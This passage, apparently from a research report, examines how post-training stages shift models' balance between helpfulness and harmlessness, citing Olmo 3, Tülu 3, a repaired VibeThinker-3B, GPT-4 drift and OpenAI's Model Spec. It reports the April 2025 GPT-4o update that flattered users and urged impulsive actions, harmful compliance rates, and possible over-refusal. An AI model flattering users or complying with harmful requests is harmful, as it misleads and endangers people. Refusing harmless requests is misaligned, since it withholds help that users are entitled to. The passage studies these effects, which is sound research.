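The reinforcement learning stage is a good test of whether harmlessness survives training on other tasks, because it covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. The developers also dropped the KL penalty so that the model could change more freely.

Harmlessness mostly survived. The developers' safety score rose by 3.0 points in the smaller Think model and 3.5 in the larger. In the Instruct models, it fell by 2.3 in the smaller and rose by 0.6 in the larger. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier open pipeline, gives similar figures for RLVR after DPO. Its average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5 in the model with 8 billion weights and from 89.0 to 88.3 in the 70-billion model. These small changes agree with the controlled comparisons, in which RLVR did far less damage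 than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers. They also suggest that something other than a KL penalty usually protects refusals during this kind of training.

The safety score changed much more, from 68.8 to 83.6, when the developers extended the larger Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. They released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. In discussing the longer run, they cover the gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following but do not explain the gain in safety.

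Some safety prompts may have entered the reinforcement learning data by accident. Part of the general chat data came from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning set, and Tülu 3 also used safety prompts. If a refusal was the reference answer for such a prompt, the judge model would have rewarded refusing.

Another set of Olmo models makes this explanation less convincing. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using one kind of task at a time or a mixture. Latif and colleagues tested these versions too:

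| Reinforcement learning on | Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | Harmful compliance, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| All four | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |

Training on general chat raised harmful compliance, as expected if the judge model mostly rewarded full, useful answers. Training on mathematics changed it little, as Cho and colleagues' covariance argument predicts for a task where success is unrelated to safety. The result for instruction following is harder to explain, because rewarding a model for meeting constraints that a program can check has no obvious connection with refusing. Olmo 3.1's largest gain was also in instruction following, so the same unknown effect might account for its safety score.

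The comparison with the base model is rough because the base model received a plain text prompt and the others a chat format. The differences among the five trained versions are more reliable. They show that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a label to predict what a stage will do to harmlessness, which depends heavily on the task and its reward.

### Repairing a released reasoning model

VibeThinker-3B is a public model made by training Qwen2.5-3B to reason. Latif and colleagues found that 15.4% of its responses to 200 harmful requests contained harmful help, counting the written reasoning as well as the answer. The figure for Qwen2.5-3B was 10.5%.

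Repairing the model took only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each training step scored the answers of 30 slightly altered copies of the model, then moved the weights towards the better copies while pulling them back towards their starting values. The reward favoured refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Afterwards, the harmful rate was 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems was 92.5%, compared with 93.0% before. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the harmful rate was 13.8%.

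That is a much smaller loss of reasoning than Huang, Hu and colleagues found when they trained models on brief refusals. However, the same Claude model supplied both the training reward and the final judgements. The researchers also acknowledge that a separate over-refusal test is needed, but they did not run one. The repaired model may have become more cautious with harmless requests too.

### When a released model changes

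Developers of commercial models rarely release the weights from each stage, so outsiders usually have to compare dated versions of a service. In an early example, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21.0% of the questions in March and 5.0% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2.0% to 8.0%.

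GPT-4 was more cautious in June, and it also gave shorter refusals with less explanation. The study covers only sensitive questions, so it can't show whether GPT-4 became better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more often. A single policy change at OpenAI probably didn't cause both models' shifts, since they changed in opposite directions over the same months.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

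The episode concerned the balance between pleasing users and being honest with them, which is related to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness but not the same. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the other reward models. This cause is familiar from multi-objective RLHF.

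That can happen without anyone changing the older rewards. Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on those rewards and a flattering one scores 0.4, so training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings then add 0 to the frank answer's score and 0.8 to the flattering one's, the totals become 1.0 and 1.2, and training favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests missed the problem, and it had asked human testers to look at tone and style without telling them to watch for sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but users in trials liked it. The trials had the same weakness as the new reward because both relied on what users liked in the short term.

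The balance in the April version of GPT-4o probably changed because OpenAI repeated post-training with a different mix of rewards, not because a later stage eroded an earlier one. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes OpenAI's description of how it trains its updates, which begins with a pretrained base model and then supervised fine-tuning. If OpenAI made the April version this way, it did not add a stage to the previous GPT-4o.

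According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, no single default personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, which is another reason why any one balance will disappoint some people. Besides withdrawing the update, OpenAI planned to change its training methods and system prompts (standing instructions), and to give users more ways to shape the model's behaviour.

### When the developer changes the target

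Some changes in balance are deliberate, most clearly OpenAI's move to safe completions in GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that OpenAI had previously trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This worked for openly malicious requests but was brittle when the intent was unclear.

OpenAI's example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user might be planning a display or building an explosive. Under the old approach, the model had to guess the user's intent, then either answer fully or refuse. The new training teaches the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, such as a general explanation that leaves out the details someone could misuse.

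This change also affects the measurements. A model that used to refuse such a question and now gives a general answer will have a lower over-refusal rate, as OpenAI intended. A judge that counts any partial help as compliance may also record more harmful compliance, even if the answer is useless to an attacker. Anyone who compares GPT-5 with an earlier model on refusals alone could easily mistake the new policy for a loss of harmlessness.

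OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI has revised the document several times. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes one revision that embraced "intellectual freedom" and aimed to list every reason a model should refuse a request. A model that answered more controversial questions after that revision would have been following it.

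In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The revision also changed some default behaviours and dropped most of the detailed style rules.

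This revision may not have moved the intended balance very far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness matters most in those cases, such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting.

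OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was still exploring ways to train them on it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A gap between a model's behaviour and the Spec may therefore be drift, or it may only mean that OpenAI has not yet trained the model on the new Spec.

### Why versions are hard to compare

Even with open models, successive versions differ in several ways at once. Olmo's Think and Instruct models were trained on different data at every stage, so Think's greater compliance with harmful requests can't be attributed to reasoning alone. For commercial models, outsiders usually don't know which data or rewards changed.

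Developers also choose which version of a model to publish. The Tülu 3 team saved its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps during RLVR and chose the final version by its math and instruction-following results. The Olmo 3 team chose its final Instruct model by average score, answer length and informal trials. Published figures therefore describe only the version the developers chose, and another version from the same run might have been more or less harmless.

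The choice of judge can change how models rank. On SORRY-Bench, when Latif and colleagues used a Claude judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a lower rate of compliance with harmful requests (3.4%) than the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (5.7%). With SORRY-Bench's own judge, GPT-5.5 had the higher rate, at 17.0% compared with 13.1% for Qwen. If a developer changes judges between two system cards, the difference in scores could come entirely from that change.

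Tests of a commercial service also measure the provider's filters along with the model. In the AILuminate test, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 115 of the 1,200 requests, and OpenAI's systems blocked another 96. The researchers counted all of these as safe. Leaving them out raised the rate of harmful compliance only from 2.5% to 3.0%, but a provider that tightened its filters between two versions could make an unchanged model look safer.

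A user setting can affect harmful compliance as much as a training stage can. Qwen3 models let the user switch written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, switching it on raised harmful compliance from 31.7% to 40.8%, a bigger rise than DPO caused in either Olmo model. In the 8-billion-weight model, the rate rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%.
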